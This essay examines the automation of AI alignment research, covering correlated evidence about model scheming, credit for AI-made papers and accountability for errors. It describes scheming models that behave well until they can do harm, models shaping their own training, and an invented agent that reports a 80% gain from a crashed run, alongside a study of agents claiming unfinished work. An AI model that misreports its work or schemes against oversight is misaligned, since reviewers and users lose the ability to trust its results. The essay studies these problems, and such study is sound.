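*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) measured how well researchers agree on a related task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% on judgements in which they were strongly confident.

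This is good evidence that the task is hard, but it doesn't show a systematic flaw. People with a shared bias could all agree and be wrong, and a test of agreement would miss the bias. For evidence of a systematic flaw, Bowkis and colleagues rely on history. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

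### Why errors get past reviewers

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-made errors to be harder to spot. Their most convincing reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest.

Suppose 100 write-ups contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. Training then removes nine of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about two errors and miss about nine, so the work looks far more reliable even though nearly as many errors get through as before.

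Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reviewer may not think to look for this, and the volume of research adds pressure to review quickly. If agents start to design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every method they tune on it.

Bowkis and colleagues also make the more speculative prediction that aligning a superintelligence may require arguments people can't follow. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. But they expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

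### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if each paper is right about its own evidence, people can still combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. They don't give numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much the shared assumption could matter.

Suppose that before reading the papers, an assessor thinks the model has a 20% chance of scheming. All ten papers report good news. A safe model would always produce good news, and a scheming model would produce it half the time in each paper. Let L be the probability that a scheming model would produce good news in all the papers. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of scheming is:

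P(scheming) = 0.2 × L / (0.2 × L + 0.8)

If the papers are independent, L is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every paper reports good news whatever the model is like. Then:

L = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

The probability of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

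| Papers, all reporting good news | Probability of scheming if independent | Probability with a 10% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 2.4% |

The shared assumption hardly matters for a single paper, so a reviewer who checks each paper separately will see little wrong. But when ten papers are combined, it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Adding more papers of the same kind barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones.

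Papers can depend on each other because the same model wrote them, their reviewers share biases, or their researchers share methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique to study a model's internals. Others don't show up even when an assessor compares every pair of papers. Suppose each of three tests has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model, and any two of them both miss it 25% of the time, as independent tests would. All three could still miss it 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected from independent tests.

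The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training to protect its goals, the conclusions of all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail together.

### Why a mistake is hard to undo

Most sciences survive bad judgement because later experiments expose it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment may lack this protection. More direct feedback is often less safe. Giving a new drug to patients directly tests whether it works, but it could kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but less informative.

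Researchers trying to make AI more capable can test their work in stages. For example, a developer who wants an AI to make money can start it with a virtual trading account and then give it a real one. If it loses money, the developer can try again. But if a developer deploys a misaligned superintelligence and it causes a catastrophe, the developer can't correct the model and try again.

A commenter on Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between releases. If so, a slightly misaligned model might cause limited harm and warn people before a more dangerous one arrives. This hope is reasonable for faults that show in ordinary use, but weaker for scheming, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well until it can do serious damage.

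### Whether human research has the same problem

The calculation with ten papers does not depend on who wrote them. Ten human teams that relied on the same false theory would leave the same 2.5% risk. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share biases and claim only that agents add further correlation.

Some evidence from forecasting supports them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as good as that of this many independent forecasters:

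n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones, and ten would count as only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people count as about 3.6 independent people.

The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier work. Forecasts are also closer to opinions than to experiments. When an agent trains a model and measures the result, some of the evidence comes from the experiment itself, so agents' papers may be less correlated than their forecasts. But agents still choose what to measure and how to interpret the results, and their shared habits would affect both choices.

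### Using different models and methods

Using models from several companies may not remove the correlation, since the three models in the forecasting study came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

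Majority voting doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

A laboratory can at least measure how often its models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a question several times and compares every answer from one model with every answer from another. The score is the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. With five answers each, there are 25 pairs. If at least one model is wrong in 15 of them, and both give the same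 wrong answer in four, the score is 4/15, or 0.27. This method requires questions with known answers, and the most important questions in a safety assessment don't have them.

Using different methods may help more than using different models. Suppose five of the ten papers rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false. The probability of scheming then falls from 2.5% to about 0.4% without any extra papers. This calculation holds only if the two assumptions are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation.

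Dung and Mai's theoretical analysis covers techniques for making AI safe, not methods of testing it, but their advice also applies well to evidence. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often. Likewise, an assessor could learn more from a mediocre test based on a new idea than from another excellent test based on the same idea as the existing ones.

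### Starting with problems that can be measured

Another reply is that agents can already work on problems with a clear score, and that this will help with problems that lack one. Responding directly to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues describe their work on failures such as sycophancy as comparatively safe to automate, because fixes are tested against a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person.

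This is a good answer to the narrow question of whether a method improves a score. But people still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues' agents improved greatly on one prompt injection benchmark but made almost no progress on another. In the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. These could be the most dangerous in a stronger model.

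Wen and colleagues' agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak supervisor trains a strong model. Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that if agents find a general way to do this, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier research. This could work, but somebody would have to confirm that the method still works on fuzzy tasks, which have no reliable answers to compare against. The agents' best method so far already lost much of its benefit on code.

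Carlsmith observes that hard-to-evaluate work can also slow AI capabilities research and many other valuable kinds of automation, so companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem. He warns that the solution may come too late, after AI systems have begun to improve each other very quickly.

In a comment on Bowkis and colleagues' summary, an engineer who tests physical AI systems, such as robots, argued that part of the problem is easier than it looks. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests covered, and add new kinds of situation as they discover them. The engineer thinks the hardest part is the narrower problem of systems that behave differently when measured. Progress on either would make individual tests more reliable but, as the engineer acknowledges, would not help with combining correlated evidence.

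### Whether readers will simply trust AI research less

Another commenter on the summary argued that Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about overconfidence. On this view, people will know that some AI-made research is bad but not which, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-made papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human papers. The main harm would be wasted effort rather than a false belief that a model is safe.

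This depends on how readers apply the discount. Suppose a cautious assessor treats each of the ten papers as much weaker evidence by assuming that a scheming model would produce good news 90% of the time instead of half the time. If the assessor still treats the papers as independent, the probability of scheming is about 8%, which is safely above 2.5%. But after 100 papers, the same method gives less than 0.001%, while the true figure is still 2.4% because the papers share an assumption. When there are many papers, the assessor therefore has to limit how far the whole collection can change the estimate, as well as discounting each paper.

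### Mapping what the evidence depends on

One proposed remedy is to draw the dependencies as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each point is a claim or a result and arrows show which points affect which others. Each point has a probability that depends on the points leading to it. In the example, the shared assumption would be one point with arrows to all ten papers, and a program could then calculate the 2.5%.

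The map also shows which research would be most useful. If testing the assumption cut its chance of being false from 10% to 5%, the probability of scheming would fall from 2.46% to about 1.3%. Ninety more papers that relied on the assumption would reduce the probability of scheming only to 2.44%.

But the answer depends heavily on a guess about how likely the assumption is to be false. If that chance is 1%, the probability of scheming is 0.3%, and if it is 30%, the probability is 7%. An assessment should therefore give whoever has to approve it the range, not just the middle figure.

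A map also leaves out any dependency that nobody thought of. One commenter compared this to a flaw in the models banks used to price bundles of mortgages before 2008. The banks had estimated how closely defaults were linked using data from a period when house prices only rose, so the models failed when prices fell. A third commenter had built prototypes of an interface that shows the assumptions and datasets that several projects share, but hadn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

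### Condensing the research

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, which people could check properly. They call this compactification. If the agent instead chose the ten most important papers, people would have to trust its choice. A separate agent would read only the condensed version and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give the condensed version a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

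For example, an agent might condense 1,000 papers on deception into three experiments and a short explanation. A person could rerun the experiments and question the explanation in a few weeks. This would also help researchers keep up with what the agents had learned.

The score has a serious gap because it rewards a summary for matching the research, even if the research is wrong. If all 1,000 papers rest on a false assumption, the best summary will lead readers to the same false conclusions. Summarizing may still help if it exposes the assumption, but the score doesn't require that. The score could also be too high if both agents are copies of one model, since the reader might guess many of the conclusions without a summary. A laboratory could correct for this by also having the reader make its predictions without the summary and counting only the improvement.

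### Breaking the judgement into parts

Scalable oversight is a group of methods that help people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Many break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides until a person needs to settle only one crucial point.

Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using these methods for a safety assessment. First, some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a normal one. Second, breaking up the question helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

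Combining the answers is also difficult. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, so that one false step refutes it. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the probabilities depend on each other. A person could judge all ten papers in the example almost perfectly and still arrive at 0.02% instead of 2.5%. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, to see whether the methods help non-experts reach the experts' answers.

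### Training on easier tasks

Developers could instead train agents on a task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can then design good new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. And if people can't judge the new tests, they can't tell whether the skill carried over.

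*TASTE* gives some idea of how far models fall short of experts at judging proposals. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a researcher strongly preferred one. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the rest did about as well as chance. When the team showed models earlier judgements, the models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which could raise their scores without improving their judgement.

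Bowkis and colleagues suggest two tests with firmer answers. Agents could work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or they could predict sets of events that depend on each other. Predicting such events would directly test whether an agent can combine correlated evidence, but an agent that does this well for elections or prices might still do it badly when the evidence is about scheming.

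In the meantime, people can hand over only some of the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes partial deference, in which people rely fully on AI systems for some tasks and keep control of others. A laboratory could let agents run experiments and search for hidden dependencies, while people decide how far the safety judgement can rely on the shared assumptions.

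## Who gets credit for work an AI system did

If agents run the experiments and people still make the important judgements, someone has to decide whose names go on the paper. In human research, authorship rewards people by helping them get a post or a grant. It also shows readers where an idea came from and who will answer for the work if it turns out to be wrong. A single author list works well when the same people do the thinking, want the reward and can answer for mistakes. An AI agent may come up with the idea, but it has no career to advance and nobody can hold it to account.

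### The rules on authorship

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to meet all four of these criteria:

1. making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
2. drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
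3. giving final approval to the published version
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

Anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the others, so a senior researcher can't exclude a junior one by never showing them the draft. Raising money, providing general supervision or editing the language isn't enough on its own to qualify someone as an author.

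ICMJE tells authors not to list an AI system as an author or cite it as one, because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It tells them to describe the system's use in the methods section if it collected or analysed data, and in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing. ICMJE added a separate section on AI in January 2026, according to Erkmen, and ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* keeps the same rule.

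The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, reached the same conclusion in 2023. COPE states that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" and, because they aren't legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. According to the rest of the statement, quoted in Oklahoma State University Library's *publisher policies*, authors are fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced.

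The places where alignment researchers usually publish have similar rules. Under arXiv's 2023 policy, authors should not list generative AI tools as authors. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of language models and held the authors responsible for the result.

None of these rules depends on whether an AI system can have an original idea. Pennock (2024) argues that authorship is less about writing a paper than about authorising it as a fair account of the evidence. On that view, a person could properly claim authorship of a paper that an agent wrote, but only after checking the evidence well enough to vouch for it.

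### Applying the rules to an automated run

Suppose a researcher called Priya wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic. She chooses the benchmarks and the scoring rule. Five AI agents then produce 150 methods, and one agent writes a paper about the highest-scoring method. Priya's colleague Omar repeats the training for that method with new random seeds and compares the paper with the logs.

Priya meets the first criterion because she designed the test. She meets the rest only if she reviews the paper critically, approves it and agrees to answer for it. Omar's new runs are probably a substantial contribution to the analysis, so Priya should offer him the chance to review, approve and answer for the paper too. The manager who paid for the processors belongs in the acknowledgements, as Omar would if he had only proofread the paper.

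The paper then has two authors, neither of whom thought of the method. This is odd but allowed, because designing a study or analysing its data counts as a substantial contribution under the rules.

The other 149 write-ups are a bigger problem. If nobody has read them, nobody meets the second or third criterion, so they have no possible author. The laboratory could still release them as data alongside the logs, but nobody should list them as publications, because Priya could then become a hyperprolific author through papers she hasn't read.

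Credit is also harder to assign when a run starts from someone else's idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 of their runs with an idea from a human researcher. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully first, but could later abandon it if another method clearly did better. If the winning method still uses the idea, the researcher contributed to the method's conception and should have the chance to become an author. If the agents dropped the idea, an acknowledgement is enough. The logs should show whether the winning method still uses it.

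Chen and colleagues' byline lists three people and no agent, although the text makes clear that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found the methods. That is easy to defend, because people designed the study and the agents were its subject. The same byline would be harder to defend on a paper that presented only the winning method, as a new fix for sycophancy, because readers would assume that the three people had invented it.

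### How companies and mathematicians sign papers

Mathematics already has several competing practices for crediting AI work. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its AI-made papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

An early example involved the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's paper disproving a conjecture about the problem listed only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog had earlier named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had produced the result and that it was wrong to single out the people who worked on the final stage. Anthropic then announced another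 disproof of the conjecture, and a commenter on Computational Complexity (2026) noted that this one listed Claude as an author.

Bubeck has a point about reward, since the people who type the final prompt may have done much less than those who built the model. But readers can't tell from a company name who checked the proof. COPE's reasons for excluding AI tools don't apply to a company, which is a legal entity and can manage copyright. ICMJE is stricter and lets a group sign under a group name only if it identifies the members who take credit and responsibility as authors. OpenAI could meet that part of the rule by keeping its name on the paper and listing the people who checked it.

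*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 paper by four theoretical physicists that also listed Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This puts a human name beside the model's contribution, but a person who only represented the model would fail ICMJE's first criterion.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) rejects all of these arrangements. It reserves credit and responsibility for humans, and makes human authors solely responsible for whether the arguments are correct and the citations complete. It also asks authors to disclose the automated tools they used. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

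| Byline | Shows who or what found the result | Names a person who answers for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Partly | No | Hides who checked the work |
| AI model | Yes | Only if people sign too | A model can't be accountable |
| Employee on a model's behalf | Yes | Yes | The employee may have contributed little |
| People only | Only with a separate disclosure | Yes | Readers may credit people with the AI system's ideas |

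Several mathematicians didn't sign the Leiden Declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* responds by defending the declaration's rule that only humans can be authors as a political statement that doesn't have to follow from a universal concept of an author. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects instead to the declaration's concern that AI systems draw on published mathematics in ways that undermine attribution. Bachman thinks this concern risks putting individual credit ahead of progress in the field.

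Much of this disagreement would matter less if papers recorded the AI system's part somewhere other than the byline. A sentence in the paper is enough for readers who want to know how a result came about to learn that a model found it. The remaining dispute is about prestige, and companies have a commercial interest in it, because a famous result with a product's name at the top is good advertising whether or not the product deserves the credit. For alignment research, the human-only byline seems best, because people may rely on the work to decide whether a model is safe and need to know whom to ask about it. But the paper also needs a detailed statement of what the agents did.

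### A contributor statement for agents

Many journals already publish statements of who did what. The usual format is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles, such as conceptualization, software, validation and writing the original draft. A person can have several roles, and several people can share one. ICMJE encourages such statements but notes that they don't settle how much someone must contribute to count as an author.

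CRediT describes people's roles, so an automated run needs some additions. For Priya and Omar's paper, the statement might look like this:

| Work | Nearest CRediT role | Who did it | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric design | Conceptualization, methodology | Priya | Chose three sycophancy benchmarks and a limit on refusals of harmless requests |
| Finding the method | Methodology, software | Five agents, one named model version | Submitted 150 methods; the paper reports number 93 |
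| Failed runs | Investigation, data curation | Agents ran them; software recorded them | 21 crashed and 17 broke a rule; all logs are public |
| Checking | Validation | Omar | Retrained the method with five new seeds; traced all 34 reported results and corrected two |
| Search for earlier work | Investigation | Omar and one agent | Found two papers that use the same main idea |
| First draft | Writing – original draft | One agent | Wrote every section |
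| Revision and approval | Writing – review and editing | Priya and Omar | Both read the whole paper and approved it |

The details matter more than the role names. "Validation: Omar" could mean a week of work or a glance at the leaderboard, but someone else can check "traced all 34 reported results". The row for failed runs shows how many attempts readers need to allow for when judging the results, and the logging software should fill in the counts.

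The computer scientist Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The paper opens with an example disclosure that names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks it did, such as finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human did all the writing. The mathematician Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, also wants authors to disclose what AI tools did, but thinks they should normally do so without advertising a particular product.

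Guo's advice suits a proof, which readers can check without knowing what produced it, but it suits alignment experiments less well. If someone later discovers that one model version tends to report the baseline's score as the new method's, readers will want to find every paper that relied on that version. The statement should therefore name the exact model version, even if this looks like an advertisement.

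### Less praise and full blame

People who honestly disclose their use of AI may be worse off for it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use a language model may deserve less praise for good output while remaining fully to blame for bad output.

The argument depends on a difference between praise and blame. People usually earn praise through their own contributions, such as skill or effort, and using an AI system can reduce these. Carelessness is enough for blame. Suppose Priya's agents find an excellent method, but her paper also includes a made-up ablation result. Her colleagues may reasonably say that the agents did the clever part. They may also reasonably ask why she approved the result, since she can be at fault for that even if she didn't make it up herself.

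*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether ordinary people judge this way. The 1,802 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, judged someone who had produced something beneficial or harmful using a standard language model, a model personalised with that person's earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit for beneficial output when the model was personalised. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful output, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who had used either kind of model more than people who had used none.

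This fits the argument fairly well, because credit changed with how much the output reflected the person, while blame mostly didn't. But the participants were members of the public judging invented cases. A hiring committee that knows how hard it is to design a good benchmark might judge Priya differently. The experiment also measured how much credit and blame people assign, which may differ from how much is deserved.

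A good objection is that heads of large laboratories have long received credit for work their students and staff did, and sometimes more credit than blame. Directing others is a skill, and so is directing agents. On this view, credit moves to different tasks instead of disappearing, and Priya should get credit for a metric that led the agents to a useful method. People can also deserve less blame than the argument suggests. If Omar made every reasonable check and missed a fault too subtle to find, it would be harsh to blame him as much as someone who checked nothing.

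Even so, the asymmetry gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. A researcher who discloses it may lose some credit but will keep all the blame, and hiding it avoids that loss of credit. Kretschmer's compulsory disclosure would help, since honest authors would no longer be the only ones to lose credit, though journals would still have to catch people who lie.

Guo would go further and deliberately reduce credit. He or she would judge a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. An advantage of this rule is that it rewards scarce contributions. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas for methods didn't improve their agents' results, so such ideas would earn little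 under Guo's rule, while a person who designed a good benchmark could earn more.

The rule is hard to apply because AI tools improve every few months. A contribution could be valuable when a researcher makes it and worthless by the time a committee reads the application, so the committee would have to judge it by the tools available when the researcher made it. The rule also works badly for checking. An AI reviewer can find many of the errors that Omar can, but the laboratory still wants Omar to look, partly because he doesn't share the agents' blind spots. He won't keep checking for long if he gets no credit for it.

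### Sources that nobody credited

Disclosing an agent's contribution doesn't show where the agent got its idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for ideas copied from earlier work. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. These documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding those sources.

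The experts knew they were looking for copying. An ordinary reviewer, who assumes that authors have cited their sources, would probably catch less of it. The study is small and the models are now old, so 24% is a poor estimate for today's agents. But however often it happens, this kind of copying is hard to detect because the agent keeps the method and changes the words.

Mathematicians have had the same problem with much better work. In October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quoted Álvaro Lozano-Robledo's complaint about examples Claude found. Someone else had to reverse-engineer them to show that they exploited work by Noam Elkies and others.

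A result can be correct and still take credit from the people who made it possible. The mathematician Olga Holtz made this point after OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A computer check can establish that a proof is correct, but it "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *No. 025*).

Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts used the term "research misconduct" for the way OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in August 2026. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that the statement OpenAI published with the results acknowledged concerns about attribution. Whether a missing citation is misconduct should depend on what the company did to find its sources, because a company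 may not know where its model got an idea, but it does know whether anyone tried to find out.

Part of the search is easy for alignment agents, because software can record every paper an agent opens and an auditor can compare that list with the references. Chen and colleagues also required each write-up to discuss related work and cite at least five references, but an agent can cite five papers and omit the one it copied. Nearly all their agents' methods for sycophancy followed an approach from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues, so a paper about the winning method should clearly credit that work.

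Credit is harder to trace when a method comes from the model's training data, because an agent can reproduce it without opening any paper, leaving no record of the source in the log. An auditor can have a separate agent search for the closest earlier methods and compare them step by step, then ask the researchers who developed the closest match whether the idea is theirs. If the search is inconclusive, Alper and colleagues recommend stating openly in the paper that a satisfactory attribution wasn't possible.

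A literature search can't find unpublished sources. Torres reports that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun suspect one of OpenAI's August proofs drew on their private discussions with ChatGPT. Outsiders can't test this because they can't see the training data. A company that wants others to trust its claims of discovery could let an independent person search its records for such conversations.

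Volunteers can also add missing credit after publication. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public project in which mathematicians revise OpenAI's write-ups, which have incomplete citations and unclear proofs. These volunteers are doing work that the original authors would normally have done, and it isn't obvious that anyone will reward them for it.

### What to reward when papers are cheap

A list of publications is a poor measure of a researcher who can produce papers with little effort by using AI. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. Readers can learn little about what any person contributed from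 the number of papers or groups.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want their field to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when hiring. Such evidence is harder to fake than a list of papers, because candidates have to explain the work and answer questions about it. But assessing it takes much more of the committee's time and may favour confident speakers.

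The alignment field could reward researchers for the work that AI agents leave to people, such as designing metrics and checking results. But researchers can end up optimizing for these rewards as easily as for rewards for papers.

This could happen quickly with checking. Suppose a laboratory pays $150 for each confirmed error. An AI reviewer that costs $4 an hour and finds a trivial error every ten minutes costs 67 cents per error, so people will send in thousands of misplaced decimals. The laboratory could limit payment to errors that change a conclusion, but then people may send in every suspicion and let someone else sort them out. If only one flag in 16 is right, as with the AI auditor in the earlier estimate, a reviewer collects $150 for every 15 false alarms. Charging more than $10 for each false alarm would make indiscriminate flagging unprofitable, but too high a charge would discourage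 people from raising well-founded doubts that they can't yet prove.

The same problem arises more slowly in metric design. If people earn credit when others use their benchmarks, they have a reason to make benchmarks that are easy to run and make new methods look good. It would be better to reward a benchmark after someone has shown that gains on it carry over to fresh tests. The prompt injection benchmark that Chen and colleagues used on its own would not have met this standard.

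Negative results are the easiest to mass-produce, because an agent can try a thousand unpromising methods and truthfully report that none worked. A failure is worth more if informed people expected the method to succeed, and a laboratory can find out by asking a few researchers for predictions before the run. If they gave the method a 70% chance and it failed, the result should change what they try next, whereas the failure of a method they gave a 1% chance only needs to be logged.

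A committee can also limit the reward for volume by asking each candidate for a few pieces of work, perhaps one metric, one check and one failure, and examining them closely. Candidates would still choose their best three from many, so the committee should draw a fourth at random from the full record. An expert might need a day to examine four pieces, which is feasible for a shortlist of five people but not for 500 applicants.

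## Who answers for errors in AI-produced alignment research

Accountability includes both credit for the work and what happens when the work is wrong. In an invented case, a company wants to release a coding assistant that sometimes tells users its code has passed tests when it has failed them. Five AI agents look for a training method that stops this. One finds a method that works on a small model, and the company asks whether the method also works on the larger model it plans to release. The agent starts the experiment on the larger model, but the training program crashes. The agent still reports that false claims fell by 80%.

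A monitoring model searches the agent's code for copied test data, finds none and approves the write-up. Hana, the reviewer, has four hours to review 12 write-ups. She spends 20 minutes on this one, reads it but not the logs, and marks the result as verified. Victor, who set her deadline and approves releases, relies on her mark. Two months later, the assistant wrongly tells an online shop that its new payment software has passed every test, and the shop loses two days of orders.

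Two other people played a part. Nadia chose the benchmark and decided what the monitor should look for. Tom launched the agents and told them never to stop before finishing a report.

### The responsibility gap

People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this breaks down for machines that learn. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had enough control over the machine, and control requires some ability to predict what it will do. If a machine's behaviour changes with experience, even its maker may be unable to predict it. The machine may then cause harm for which no one seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, which is the responsibility gap. In the invented case, nobody told the agent to make up a result or programmed it to.

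Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is several problems with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | All four people can say that they didn't invent the result |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the system's behaviour to the people it affected | Nobody can tell the shop why the agent reported a crashed run as a success |
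| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A regulator that relied on the company's safety report can't say what evidence supported it |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | Nobody had the job of comparing the write-up with the logs |

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better logs would help the company explain the error to the shop, but wouldn't make anyone guilty of it. A laboratory can do most about the gap in active responsibility, because that gap exists before any harm occurs and the laboratory can close it by giving someone the job.

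Some philosophers deny that there is a gap in blame. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can have enough control over whether it causes harm, even without controlling what it does at each moment. On this view, people remain answerable for what they chose to delegate. Tom could have predicted a false sentence like this one, though not its exact content. In Lee and colleagues' test of agents on open scientific problems, 68 of the 135 submissions claimed work that the agent had never completed. Matthias's argument is weaker once someone has measured how often a system fails in a given way, because an operator can then plan for that kind of failure.

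But this reply doesn't cover every case, because people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. Suppose Tom had given sensible instructions, Hana had spent four hours with the logs, and the agent had made an error too subtle for any reviewer to find. Blaming either of them would be unfair, but the company would still owe the shop an explanation and probably compensation, because it chose to use agents and profited from the release.

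### Many hands and the nearest human

Responsibility for errors is hard to assign here because there are many contributors as well as an unpredictable agent. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the first difficulty in decisions made by many officials and called it the problem of many hands. He judged each official separately, and rejected the views that the person at the top takes all the responsibility or that the group shares it as a whole. He held an official responsible if their action or omission helped cause the outcome and they didn't act out of ignorance or under compulsion.

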